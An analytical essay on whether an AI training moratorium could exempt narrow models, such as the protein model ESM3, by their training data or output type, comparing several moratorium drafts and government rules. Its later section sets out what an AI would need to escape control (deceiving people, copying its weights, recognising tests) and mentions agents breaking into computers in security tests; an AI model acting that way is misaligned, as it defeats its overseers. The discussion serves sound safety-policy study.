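# Exempting narrow AI from a training moratorium by its training data or its outputs

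## What are training-data domain and output modality, and how would they define exempt AI?

A training moratorium forbids training AI models above a set limit, usually an amount of computation. Its proponents mostly worry about general systems that might come to outperform humans at every mental task and that nobody would know how to control. But a limit on computation applies equally to a model learning English and a model learning the shapes of proteins, so it also stops some large scientific models that the proponents don't object to. Some proposals would exempt this class of models from the moratorium.

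A moratorium that exempts narrow AI needs a rule for which models qualify. The rule could exempt a model based on its training-data domain, which is the kind of data it learned from (such as protein sequences or weather records), or its output modality, which is the kind of output it produces (anything except natural language).

### Why the test has to work before training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known draft of a moratorium. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that the halt should come before a dangerous model exists, because once someone has trained one, governments must police its use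 as well as its training, which requires more invasive controls.

The exemption has to depend on things an inspector can find in the developer's plan, such as what data the model will be trained on and what kind of output it is built to produce. Testing the finished model's abilities comes too late, because by then the model is a file that someone can copy.

Computation suits this kind of advance check because, as Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning trade secrets. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models that use a lot of computation pose minimal concerns and some that use little are risky. They therefore recommend a computation limit only as a first filter, followed by closer scrutiny. A moratorium omits that scrutiny,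 so the limit's errors stand unless an exemption corrects them. Scher and colleagues accept some of this and propose explicit carve-outs for safe, "application-specific" AI such as self-driving cars. It is hard to define "application-specific" in terms an inspector can check.

### A protein model next to a language model

Both criteria depend on how these models work, and the easiest way in is to put two of them side by side.

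A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, which store what the model has learned. The model takes in data as a sequence of tokens. For a language model such as gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025, a token is a word or part of a word. For a protein model, it is typically an amino acid, one link in the chain that makes up a protein. The complete set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. ESM3, the protein model presented in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024), has a vocabulary of 29 tokens for sequences: the 20 standard amino acids, four unusual ones, and five markers for things like the start of a chain or a hidden position.

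Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of data. ESM3's developers hide a random set of positions *m* in a protein *x*, and the model assigns a probability to each possible token at every hidden position. Training then adjusts the weights to shrink this loss, averaged over many proteins and many choices of *m*:

loss = −(1/|m|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the visible part of x), summed over the positions i in m

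The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the amino acids that were actually there. Chatbot developers use nearly the same quantity, −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). Filling gaps instead of predicting the next token doesn't distinguish protein models from language models, since Google's 2018 text model BERT also fills gaps. The protein model ESM-1b contains a BERT-style transformer, according to *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models*. (The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current chatbots.) Hayes and colleagues also found that a basic transformer worked very well for ESM3, with one added component for the coordinates of atoms.

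Some DNA models also borrow a tokenization method that many text models use. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) describes how DNABERT-2 builds its 4,096 tokens by repeatedly merging letters that often occur together.

The vocabulary and the output layer do differ, but the output layer, which determines what a model can emit, is a small part of the whole. In the largest ESM3, this layer takes 6,144 numbers for each position in the protein and turns them into one score per token, and the scores become probabilities. For amino acids, the last step uses a grid of 6,144 × 29 weights, about 178,000 of the model's 98.5 billion. A text model of the same width with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens would need about 1.2 billion weights for that step, still only about one in eighty if its total size were the same.

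An exemption that excluded "language models" by name would exclude ESM3, a protein model. EvolutionaryScale's announcement, *ESM3*, calls it a "frontier language model for the life sciences", and Live Science's *'ChatGPT moment for biology'* describes it as a large language model similar to GPT-4. The drafter therefore has to write "natural language", meaning a language such as English or Mandarin that people speak, write or sign.

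Post-training is further training of an existing model. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and it also works on protein models such as ESM3. The ESM3 team had the model generate several proteins for each prompt, scored them, paired good ones with bad ones, and tuned the model to favour the good ones. According to the *Science* supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, 2025), this raised the largest model's success rate from 27% to 66% on a set of hard design problems that require amino acids far apart in the chain to meet at exact points in space.

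Such gains can take little computation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training enhancements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation, while fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the computation used for pretraining. They would therefore count only pretraining towards a threshold. (Their 1% figure predates the heavy use of computation on reinforcement learning for reasoning models.) An exemption would have to take later training into account, because even a small amount can introduce a kind of data or output that the original model never had.

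### Counting the arithmetic

The unit for a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single step of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. For a transformer the usual estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each weight should change takes about four more.

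The largest ESM3 model has 98.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens, in 430,000 steps of about 4.2 million tokens each. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives an estimate of 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations for the training run, within about one percent of the 1.07 × 10²⁴ that Hayes and colleagues report. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip running at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, the ESM3 run would have taken about 5,600 of those chips a week, and it would have taken them longer in practice because real training never reaches full speed.

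Hayes and colleagues also report 771 billion *unique* tokens. Putting that figure into the formula would give 4.6 × 10²³, less than half the true total, because the model was trained on many of those tokens more than once and each repeat takes as much arithmetic as the first pass.

That mistake would change the legal result, because the draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10²² to 10²⁴. Among the ESM3 models, the versions with 1.4 billion parameters would need no approval, the one with 7.7 billion (2.47 × 10²² FLOP) would need it, and the largest would exceed the prohibition threshold by about 7%.

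The run exceeded the limit by only seven percent, and stopping at 400,000 steps would have kept it just under, so a developer in that position might not need an exemption. Evo 2, a DNA model, would need more than a small cut in training. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* reports that it has 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion tokens. If the model saw each token about once, the same formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

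However, Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that a newer family of protein models, with at most 6 billion parameters, matches and sometimes exceeds far larger models of the previous generation. The largest model in the new family took 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B*, which puts it well within the monitored band. Size may not be the main factor in predicting the shape of a known protein. In the supplement's comparison on one standard test set, the largest ESM3 scored 0.880, while AlphaFold2, a much smaller specialist model from 2021, scored 0.903. The case for large training runs is stronger in protein design. The largest ESM3 solved the hard design problems 66% of the time after post-training, compared with 37% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 48% for RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program. A moratorium without exemptions would therefore leave most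 of computational biology alone, but it would still set back work that benefits from the largest models.

### The two criteria

A model meets the **data-domain criterion** if all the data used to set its weights, in pretraining or post-training, is of a permitted kind.

A drafter can specify the permitted kinds of data by listing them, as in "protein sequences, weather records and medical images", or by a single exclusion, as in "anything that contains no natural language". A model trained on chess moves would qualify under the exclusion but not under the list.

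A model meets the **output-modality criterion** if it cannot emit natural language.

"Cannot emit" has to refer to words and sentences produced *as* language, in text or in sound. The one-letter codes for amino acids can spell THREAT, and a protein model might well produce those six letters in a row without being able to write English. If that counted as emitting language, no model with letters in its vocabulary would pass.

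The data-domain criterion concerns the data a model was trained on, and the output-modality criterion concerns the kind of output the finished model produces. Inspectors can partly check both in advance, since a developer chooses the datasets and the output layer before the run begins. But whoever trains the model next could choose differently. Checking data is also more intrusive than measuring computation, because nobody can certify that a dataset is free of language without looking inside it, whereas a cloud provider can count a customer's operations without seeing the training data.

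The words "every piece" matter for ESM3, because its developers trained it on more than sequences and structures. They also used keywords that describe what a protein does. The model reads these keywords in coded form and can also predict them, and a small extra network turns its predictions back into words. In the last 30,000 training steps, which take the largest version over 10²⁴ FLOP, the developers added the names of the organisms the proteins came from, using a vocabulary of 40,000 taxonomic terms. Although none of this is conversational text, a ban on any natural language in training would, read literally, bar ESM3, and a ban on any in the output probably would too. Its predecessor ESM-2 is a clearer example of a model without language. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* describes its training as filling in masked amino acids in roughly 65 million distinct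 protein sequences.

### Four combinations

Language can appear in a model's training data, its output, both, or neither. It appears in both for the text model gpt-oss-120B and in neither for ESM-2, so the two criteria classify each of these models the same way. They give different results for the mixed cases. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022, was trained on captioned pictures and outputs only pictures. The Generative Spoken Language Model, which researchers at Facebook released in 2021, was trained on audio recordings of people talking, with no transcripts, and outputs speech.

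| Language in training data? | Language in output? | Example | Data-domain criterion | Output-modality criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | gpt-oss-120B | Bars | Bars |
| Yes | No | Stable Diffusion | Bars | Exempts |
| No, if recorded speech isn't language | Yes | Generative Spoken Language Model | Exempts | Bars |
| No | No | ESM-2 | Exempts | Exempts |

(The table applies the "no natural language" version of the data-domain criterion, and ignores the size of the models. Only gpt-oss-120B is big enough for the draft agreement to prohibit.)

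Which models belong in the third row depends on whether "language" includes recorded speech. If it means only text, a model trained on recordings belongs there, because it can talk despite having no language in its training data. If speech counts too, and it's hard to see why it shouldn't, that model moves to the first row and the third row is nearly empty, because a model that produces sentences must have learned to do so from language in its data. On this broader definition, any model that passes the data-domain criterion should also pass the output-modality criterion, at least until someone trains it further or connects it to another model. The output-modality criterion would then be the more lenient of the two, and in practice it would also exempt models like Stable Diffusion.

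### Two kinds of error

The criterion makes a **false exemption** when it lets a dangerous model through and a **false prohibition** when it bars a harmless one. Heim and Koessler describe the same problem for computation limits, which catch too many models if set low and too few if set high.

Suppose a developer trained a speech model only on recordings and scaled it up until it could do what the best chatbots do. A data-domain criterion that recognised only text as language would falsely exempt it. If a hospital group wanted to train a very large model that output only images, using X-rays and the radiologists' written notes, the criterion would bar the model because of the notes. That would be a false prohibition if the model was harmless.

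A false prohibition can be corrected later with a waiver, after some delay to science, but a false exemption may be impossible to reverse. Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning to set their own threshold low, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and they think the harm from setting it too high would be massive. By the same logic, a drafter should accept quite a few false prohibitions to avoid one false exemption, although a rule that blocks a lot of obviously harmless work will probably lose support.

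Both definitions also depend on the word "dangerous", which has to refer to the dangers the moratorium was written to prevent. ESM3 is unlikely to take over the world, but its developers evidently saw some risk in its predictions about viral proteins. When they prepared a small version for open release, they altered the training data in a way that made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins, while its predictions for other proteins stayed about as good as before. Exempting the full model would not be an error under a moratorium aimed only at superintelligence, but it might be a serious one if the moratorium also covers engineered pathogens.

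## Who has proposed such exemptions, and what do the texts say?

Almost nobody has written either criterion into a moratorium as a working rule. Most people who want to halt large training runs also want to exempt cancer detectors, self-driving cars and protein models, but they tend to list such uses or let an official decide which projects are safe. The clearest proposal to exempt AI by its training data is less than a sentence long, and its author offered to drop it.

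### Yudkowsky's one exception

In March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in TIME magazine that six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on computation that would fall as training methods improved.

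He added that, with unlimited freedom to write laws, he might allow a single exception for AIs trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, using no text from the internet and stopping before they started "talking or planning". If this complicated things even slightly, he would drop the exception and shut everything down.

Only the condition about internet text is a data-domain criterion, and it is looser than a ban on all natural language. Read literally, it would let a developer train on a million textbooks scanned from paper. The condition about biology concerns the model's purpose. The one about talking and planning sets a limit on ability, which an inspector can't check from a developer's plan. Someone would have to test the model again and again during training and halt the run at the right moment, which assumes that they have a good test for planning. (Yudkowsky was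 writing for a general magazine, so it's a bit unfair to read him as if he were drafting a treaty.)

He explained the exception the next day, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He didn't expect anyone to learn to control superhuman AI within a few years, and one of the few alternatives he could see was to make people smarter. He called this a "Hail Mary pass" but thought it had some chance of going right, so he had left room for AI in biology.

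So he chose biology largely for its benefits. A weather model trained without any text might be just as safe, but it would not qualify for his exemption, because better forecasts don't make people smarter. Exempting harmless models in general would require a different rule.

In the interview he repeated the conditions about biology and internet text but left out the one about talking and planning, perhaps for brevity. He also said that to predict the next word of everyone who writes online, a model has to become good at predicting how people talk, think and plan. He didn't give this as his reason for excluding internet text, but it would be a natural one.

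### The draft agreement from the same institute

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at the same institute in November 2025 exempts AI based on its intended use and does not include Yudkowsky's exception.

Besides its limits of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the proposed agreement sets one of 10²³ for post-training, mainly to deal with models that existed before it. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The weights of many of these are public, so governments can't stop people from running them, but they could still stop people from retraining them heavily. Monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP because hobbyists are unlikely to use that much by accident. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach 10²² and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

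These limits also affect how someone could later modify an exempt scientific model. Fine-tuning counts as a separate training run, and nobody has to report a run below 10²² FLOP. By the usual estimate, that is enough to train a model the size of the largest ESM3 on about 17 billion more tokens. Unless the terms of the exemption forbade it, the developer could use English text for those tokens and so add language to a protein model without asking anyone.

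Under Article II, the parties must assume that any project that exceeds the limits without permission aims to create superintelligence. If the developers of the largest ESM3, a protein model, had trained it under this agreement without an exemption, governments would have had to treat their work as a superintelligence project.

Article IV(4) lets the agreement's technical body authorise "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology", along with any other activity its Director-General deems safe. The United States and China, the initial members of the Executive Council above the technical body, can each veto a decision. A carve-out can allow supervised training above 10²⁴ FLOP or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

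Article IV(4) exempts AI by purpose and gives a few examples to guide the Director-General. One example, "medical technology", could mean a network that finds tumours in X-rays or a chatbot trained on most of the internet to give medical advice. A criterion based on the domain of the training data would separate the two. Under Article IV(4), both are candidates for exemption, and the Director-General has no stated test for telling them apart.

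A variant of *Article IV* appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same examples but requires a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for a carve-out. It is laxer about ordinary runs in the monitored band, where a developer has approval after 30 days without a reply unless the agency has asked for more time. Even this version has no exception for biology models trained without internet text.

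### Inspectors would see the data but have no rule about it

Scher and colleagues would give inspectors nearly everything they need to apply a data-domain criterion. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer's government must submit all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The technical body can also turn down a run if it doesn't get enough access to the data. Since training data may include medical records or trade secrets, staff would see it under supervision, with a log of who looked at what.

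An inspector with that access could find out whether a supposed protein dataset contained English, but no rule in the draft depends on whether it does. The inspectors' specific task is to check that the training code uses only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist.

The Whitelist doesn't separate scientific models from language models either. It includes network designs, tokenisation, training algorithms, and ways of selecting and generating data. It is meant to catch new methods, which would be evidence of forbidden research. ESM3 is mostly a standard transformer, so a list that permitted its design would also permit the design of most chatbots. A drafter could perhaps use the entries on data selection to exclude language data, but Scher and colleagues don't suggest this.

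Article VIII comes closer to a general definition of harmless AI, but it governs research, not training runs. It permits and even encourages "application-specific" work that doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Its examples include drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. A drug-discovery project could therefore be lawful research and still need a carve-out to train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP.

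That definition depends on the effects of the research, which can extend beyond one field. Suppose a team finds a way to train protein transformers with a tenth of the computation. The method might work just as well for transformers trained on English text, in which case it would fall under the ban on large improvements in training general-purpose AI. A division of the technical body would decide such cases and could redraw the boundary as the technology changed.

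Scher and colleagues argue that the definition of AI has to cover more than large language models because superintelligence is a "moving target". They worry that a ban on machine learning alone would push researchers towards other methods that didn't technically meet the definition. A ban that applied only to models that produce language would presumably create the same incentive. Scher and colleagues admit that their broad definition may catch obviously safe software, such as spellcheckers and image recognition, and they leave later drafters to fix this.

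They would also have preferred to limit models by ability, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### PauseAI and Aguirre on narrow AI

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee the systems are safe. It notes that this doesn't target narrow systems "like image recognition used for diagnosing cancer", but it doesn't define "narrow".

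PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has over 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or will probably exceed GPT-4's capabilities. The largest ESM3 has about a tenth of those parameters and used about a tenth of that computation, so it is under both limits. The clause on capabilities is harder to apply, because ESM3 is surely better than GPT-4 at designing proteins, and that could be enough to prohibit it if the proposal didn't include the words "general AI". The exemption depends mostly on those two words, and PauseAI doesn't say how to apply them.

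Another part of the same proposal has no exemption for narrow AI. An international agency would have to approve every new training run above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters. Even ESM3's smallest version, with 1.4 billion, would need approval. PauseAI also supports a ban on training with copyrighted material, partly to slow progress towards superintelligence. This ban would probably restrict text models much more than protein models, but it depends on who owns the data, not on what kind of data it is.

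In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines narrow AI as a system that developers deliberately train for a particular task or a small set of tasks, and that they have to retrain before it can do anything else. His examples are chess programs and image recognisers. The definition does not depend on whether the system learned from language or produces it. A translation program would therefore be narrow, but a robot that could learn any household job by watching videos would not.

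His main policy for human-level AI targets systems that are highly autonomous, very general and very capable at once, which he thinks pose the worst risks. Their developers would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless, and in some cases they could face criminal charges. Developers could claim a "safe harbor" with ordinary liability if their system lacked one of the three properties or if they could guarantee that it was manageable. A self-driving car, for instance, is autonomous but narrow, so its developer would avoid the extra liability but still have to follow today's regulations.

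This is relief from liability, not permission to exceed a limit on training. Aguirre also wants hard limits on computation. He says that what governments prohibit outright should be defined as crisply as possible, but that what they only manage can have grey areas, because institutions can work through those case by case. After an accident, for instance, a court can examine the finished system and decide whether it was general.

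Aguirre also describes a tool that would make a data-domain criterion easier to enforce. With the right security features, AI chips could produce a cryptographic proof that a developer had used a particular program, dataset and amount of computation to make a model. An inspector could then examine a dataset once and later confirm that the developer had trained on that dataset and no other. (Aguirre proposes no data-domain exemption himself, though he would count a teacher model's computation towards the total of a model trained on its outputs.)

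### ControlAI and the idea of a bounded system

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published a plan in 2024, *A Narrow Path*, to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. The plan relies on four conditions: no AIs that improve other AIs, no AIs that can break out of their environment, no "unbounded" AIs, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps systems below superhuman level at general tasks.

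Andrea Miotti, who founded the group, explained the condition on unbounded AI in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He wants AI developers to be able to say, before they deploy a system, which dangerous things it won't be able to do, just as engineers can work out how much weight a bridge will hold before they build it. A system is bounded if its developers can do this.

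Of these proposals, Miotti's examples come closest to using both criteria together. His first is a network that scans for cancer. Its developer can point out that it learned only from images of cancer and can output only text, and can be fairly confident that it won't hack other computers or improve itself. He makes a similar argument for AlphaFold, which can output only protein structures. He acknowledges that the developer may not be completely certain, and that giving the system access to other tools would weaken the case.

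The cancer scanner outputs text, which Miotti counts as a reassuring limit, but under an output-modality criterion the same fact would count against an exemption. If the scanner prints only "benign" or "malignant", it clearly isn't a language model, though a drafter would have to word the criterion so that a fixed set of labels didn't count as language. If it writes whole reports, it fails the criterion, however narrow its training was.

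His third example is a general system that talks. Its developer might show that it can't help with chemistry because there was no chemistry in its training data, as long as it hadn't picked any up while learning English. That condition is hard to meet, since ordinary English is full of references to cooking, medicines and cleaning products. The example also differs from a data-domain criterion, because the developer excludes a dangerous subject from the training data but keeps language in.

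Miotti treats training data and outputs as evidence about what a system can do, but they don't settle on their own whether it is bounded. He prefers to let developers find their own ways to prove that. When the interviewer suggested that "unbounded" just meant "general", he disagreed, because he thinks developers could in principle bound a general system too. A narrow system wouldn't automatically pass his test. Help with biological weapons is one of his standard examples of a dangerous capability, so the developers of a protein model would have to explain what it can do with viruses.

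### Three governments that use data or output

The European Union, the United States and California have each written legal texts that use training data or outputs as criteria for which AI developers must report to the government or document their work. None of these texts was written as a moratorium.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 come closest to a criterion based on the type of output. They explain which models count as "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act, and therefore which developers have duties such as keeping technical documentation. A model probably counts if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate either language, as text or audio, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.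 It includes image and video generators because they can make many different things on request, although it considers them narrower.

The Commission presents this as an indication, not a strict rule. The guidelines exclude a model that transcribes speech, even if it passes 10²³ FLOP and produces language, because it does only one job. They also exclude models for playing chess or predicting the weather. Some models that produce language are plainly narrow, so even a regulator that starts from output ends up considering purpose.

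The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, based its reporting requirements partly on training data. Developers had to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The largest ESM3 model used about ten times that many. Yudkowsky would have exempted AI for biology from an otherwise general ban, while the order singled out the same field for extra scrutiny. The two positions are compatible because he was worried about systems that take over and the order was partly about biological weapons.

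Because of the word "primarily", a developer could have loosened the rule by adding English text to the training data. Once biological sequences no longer made up most of the data, the threshold would have risen from 10²³ to 10²⁶.

California's law on frontier AI, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses both ideas in a vaguer form. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a "broad data set", designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law doesn't define "broad". ESM3's developers trained it on billions of proteins from across the living world, which could count as a very broad data set or as a single narrow kind of data. The law's main duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

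### One protein model under every text

The largest ESM3 makes a convenient test case, because it is big enough to exceed some of these limits and doesn't produce sentences.

| Text | Basis for the distinction | Position of the largest ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay | Purpose, data and ability | Probably exempt |
| Scher and colleagues | Purpose, by example and official decision | Prohibited without a carve-out |
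| PauseAI | Example | Below the prohibition limit, but needs approval |
| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Ordinary liability |
| *A Narrow Path* | What the developer can show in advance | Depends on its abilities with viruses |
| European Commission guidelines | Output, corrected by purpose | Not general-purpose |
| US executive order (revoked) | Data | Above the reporting threshold |
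| California's law | Breadth of data and generality of output | Below the size limit |

Among the moratorium proposals, only Yudkowsky's would exempt a model partly because of the kind of data it learned from, and he never drafted the clause. A usable clause would have to specify how much forbidden text a dataset may contain, who checks it, and whether the exemption survives further training. The governments' rules are closer to something an official could apply, but they can be less precise than a moratorium because, if the Commission misjudges a model, a company only writes unnecessary documents or omits some it should have written.

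## Does danger depend on language?

Both criteria assume that a model without language can't do the things a moratorium is meant to prevent. This is fairly plausible if the danger is an AI that escapes human control, but much less plausible if it is a new pathogen or a faster race towards superintelligence.

### The argument from text to danger

The case for exempting models by their training data goes roughly like this:

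1. To escape human control and stay free of it, an AI needs broad knowledge of people, computers and its own situation.
2. Text is the main large source of that knowledge.
3. So a model trained without text stays confined to its subject.

Escaping control takes a lot of ordinary knowledge. The AI would have to know that people can switch it off, how to persuade or deceive them, and how to copy its weights to another computer. It would also help the AI to know whether its developers were testing it or using it for real, which is part of what researchers call situational awareness. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, similarly suggest that acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a world of narrow tools may carry less risk of losing control. They give this as a reason to study narrow AI but don't test the claim.

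The premise about text is also reasonable. People have written an enormous amount about persuasion, network security and, lately, how AI companies test their models. A protein database contains none of this. If Yudkowsky is right about what it takes to predict people's writing, a model trained to predict text also learns skills such as planning.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made the best case for keeping such knowledge out of an AI in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine asking a powerful AI to design a city's transit system and checking its proposal before anyone builds it. If the AI knows a great deal about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI had no way to tailor it to the reviewers. If it also knows what people tend to approve of, the design may look good for that reason alone, so its looking good is weaker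 evidence that it is good.

For the same reason, an AI that knows nothing about safety inspectors will find it hard to mislead them. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about software bugs, because an AI that models people accurately differs only slightly from one that uses the model to manipulate them. A mistake in its design could be enough to turn the first into the second.

A year later, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, included a version of the idea called "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics, which should leave it less able to deceive people.

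Recent events fit the argument. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests, and all of those agents ran on models trained on language. But nearly every capable agent is built on a language model, so these incidents don't show what an equally capable agent without language would do.

One difficulty is that even abstract tasks leak some information about the people who set them, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out. From a collection of puzzles, for instance, a model can learn something about what puzzle designers find interesting. A protein database presumably leaks a little as well, since biologists chose which organisms to study. This information seems trivial compared with what a model can learn about people from a library of novels, but nobody knows how much a far more capable system could infer from it.

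An AI that knows nothing about people is also harder to use, because someone has to turn a vague wish into an exact specification. It may also be harder to supervise, since people can't easily question it about its reasoning. These problems matter little for a model that predicts protein structures but would matter a great deal for a general system, which is one reason developers are unlikely to build general systems this way without legal pressure.

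### Why biology data might be safer

After Yudkowsky proposed in TIME an exception for biology, a reader asked online why biology data should be safer than text. The reader suggested that an AI trained on biology data would pick up Darwinian habits and become just as dangerous as one trained on text.

Natural selection shaped every protein in ESM3's training data, but a protein sequence contains no record of an animal hiding from a predator or deceiving a rival. A model that fills in missing amino acids learns which combinations fold and work. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky probably meant problems such as working out from thousands of samples which genes control which others, and a model could get very good at that without learning how to stay alive.

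That answer works for gene and protein sequences, but biology covers much more. A developer could train a model on brain recordings from thousands of people, matched to the choices they made, and the model could learn in fair detail how people make decisions. The dataset would plainly be biological and would contain no text. Protein data is reassuring because it contains almost no information about people or computers. That isn't true of all biological data, so an exemption for "biology" would be too broad.

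Kumar and Garrabrant would probably agree that excluding text isn't enough. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a computer program is much less likely to develop a model of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. A criterion that excluded only text would still allow training on that video.

### Reasoning without language

The output-modality criterion depends on a stronger claim, because it exempts a model trained on any amount of text as long as the model can't produce text. This exemption is safe only if a system that can't express itself in language also can't do the dangerous kinds of thinking. At least in people, being unable to express oneself in language doesn't rule out such thinking.

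*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of research on whether thought depends on language. Some of the best evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce or understand language, usually after brain damage. They struggle with both words and grammar, so the problem isn't just in moving the mouth or hearing sounds. Yet some can still solve mathematical problems, make plans, reason about cause and effect, and work out what another person believes.

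Brain scans of healthy people also suggest that thought does not require language. Understanding and producing sentences activates a network of areas in the left hemisphere. That network is largely inactive while people do arithmetic or formal logic, read computer code, or think about what is going on in someone else's mind, all of which rely on other parts of the brain. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is not necessary for any form of thought that researchers have tested, though they allow that someone may yet find an exception.

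They also find that language isn't sufficient for reasoning. Some people with genetic disorders speak nearly normally despite an intellectual disability, and brain damage can impair a person's reasoning while leaving their language intact.

Watumull disputes this view of language in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, replying that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself, and does not merely express them. He argues from the philosophy of art and from a theory of grammar in the tradition of the linguist Noam Chomsky. The patients who can still do algebra seem more relevant than these arguments to the narrow question of whether reasoning can continue after language is lost.

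Most adults with aphasia used language for decades before they lost it, so they show that a mind can work without language, but not whether it could have developed without it. Fedorenko and colleagues address this with studies of deaf children whose hearing parents didn't know sign language. Some of these children had little or no access to language for years. They could still learn mathematics, reason about causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world, although some kinds of reasoning developed late. But these children had human brains and lived among people. ESM3 has neither advantage, so it would be a mistake to infer from the children's abilities that a protein model can plan.

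The findings do undermine the output-modality criterion, because they show that humans, at least, can think without being able to produce sentences. A person with severe aphasia would meet the criterion while still being able to calculate, plan and guess what someone else is thinking. Similarly, a developer could train a model on most of the internet, restrict its output to images or robot movements, and meet the criterion without removing anything the model had learned about people.

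The case for the data-domain criterion is stronger. Fedorenko and colleagues call language a critical source of information about the world, and they doubt that humans would have been so successful without a way to pass knowledge between generations. A machine trained on internet text gets that accumulated knowledge all at once, while one trained on protein sequences gets almost none of it, however well it might reason.

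A drafter could test for the properties that make an AI act on its own instead of testing for language. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists three: enough intelligence to learn things and apply them, some means of affecting the world (which the paper calls "affordances"), and a tendency to pursue goals. Language is not among them, and a system could have all three without producing a sentence. Whether game-playing programs already plan or deceive is partly an empirical question.

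The same paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals. It would presumably learn from a great deal of human language, because it would have to distinguish what people say from what is true. Both criteria would probably bar it, even though its designers intend it as a safer alternative to today's agents. If they are right about its safety, barring it would be a false prohibition.

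### Harm within the domain

A model can also be dangerous because it is very good at its subject. Someone could use it to do harm deliberately, even while it remains under human control.

In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked when the researchers made and tested them in a laboratory. The result suggests that a model trained without English text can help design a working virus. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and doctors hope to use them against bacteria that resist antibiotics, but the same ability might one day help someone design a harmful virus.

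A model's lack of language does offer some protection. A chatbot can explain a procedure to a beginner and correct their mistakes, while a genome model produces a string of letters that most people can't interpret. Its user needs to know what to ask for and how to make something physical from the output. This makes misuse by amateurs less likely, but does little to stop a well-equipped laboratory or a state weapons programme.

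The risk of biological weapons depends more on which organisms are in the training data than on whether the data includes language. The developers of Evo 2, a large DNA model, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. A version trained with those viruses would be as free of language as one trained without them, so both exemption criteria would treat the two alike, but a rule about biological weapons would have to distinguish between them.

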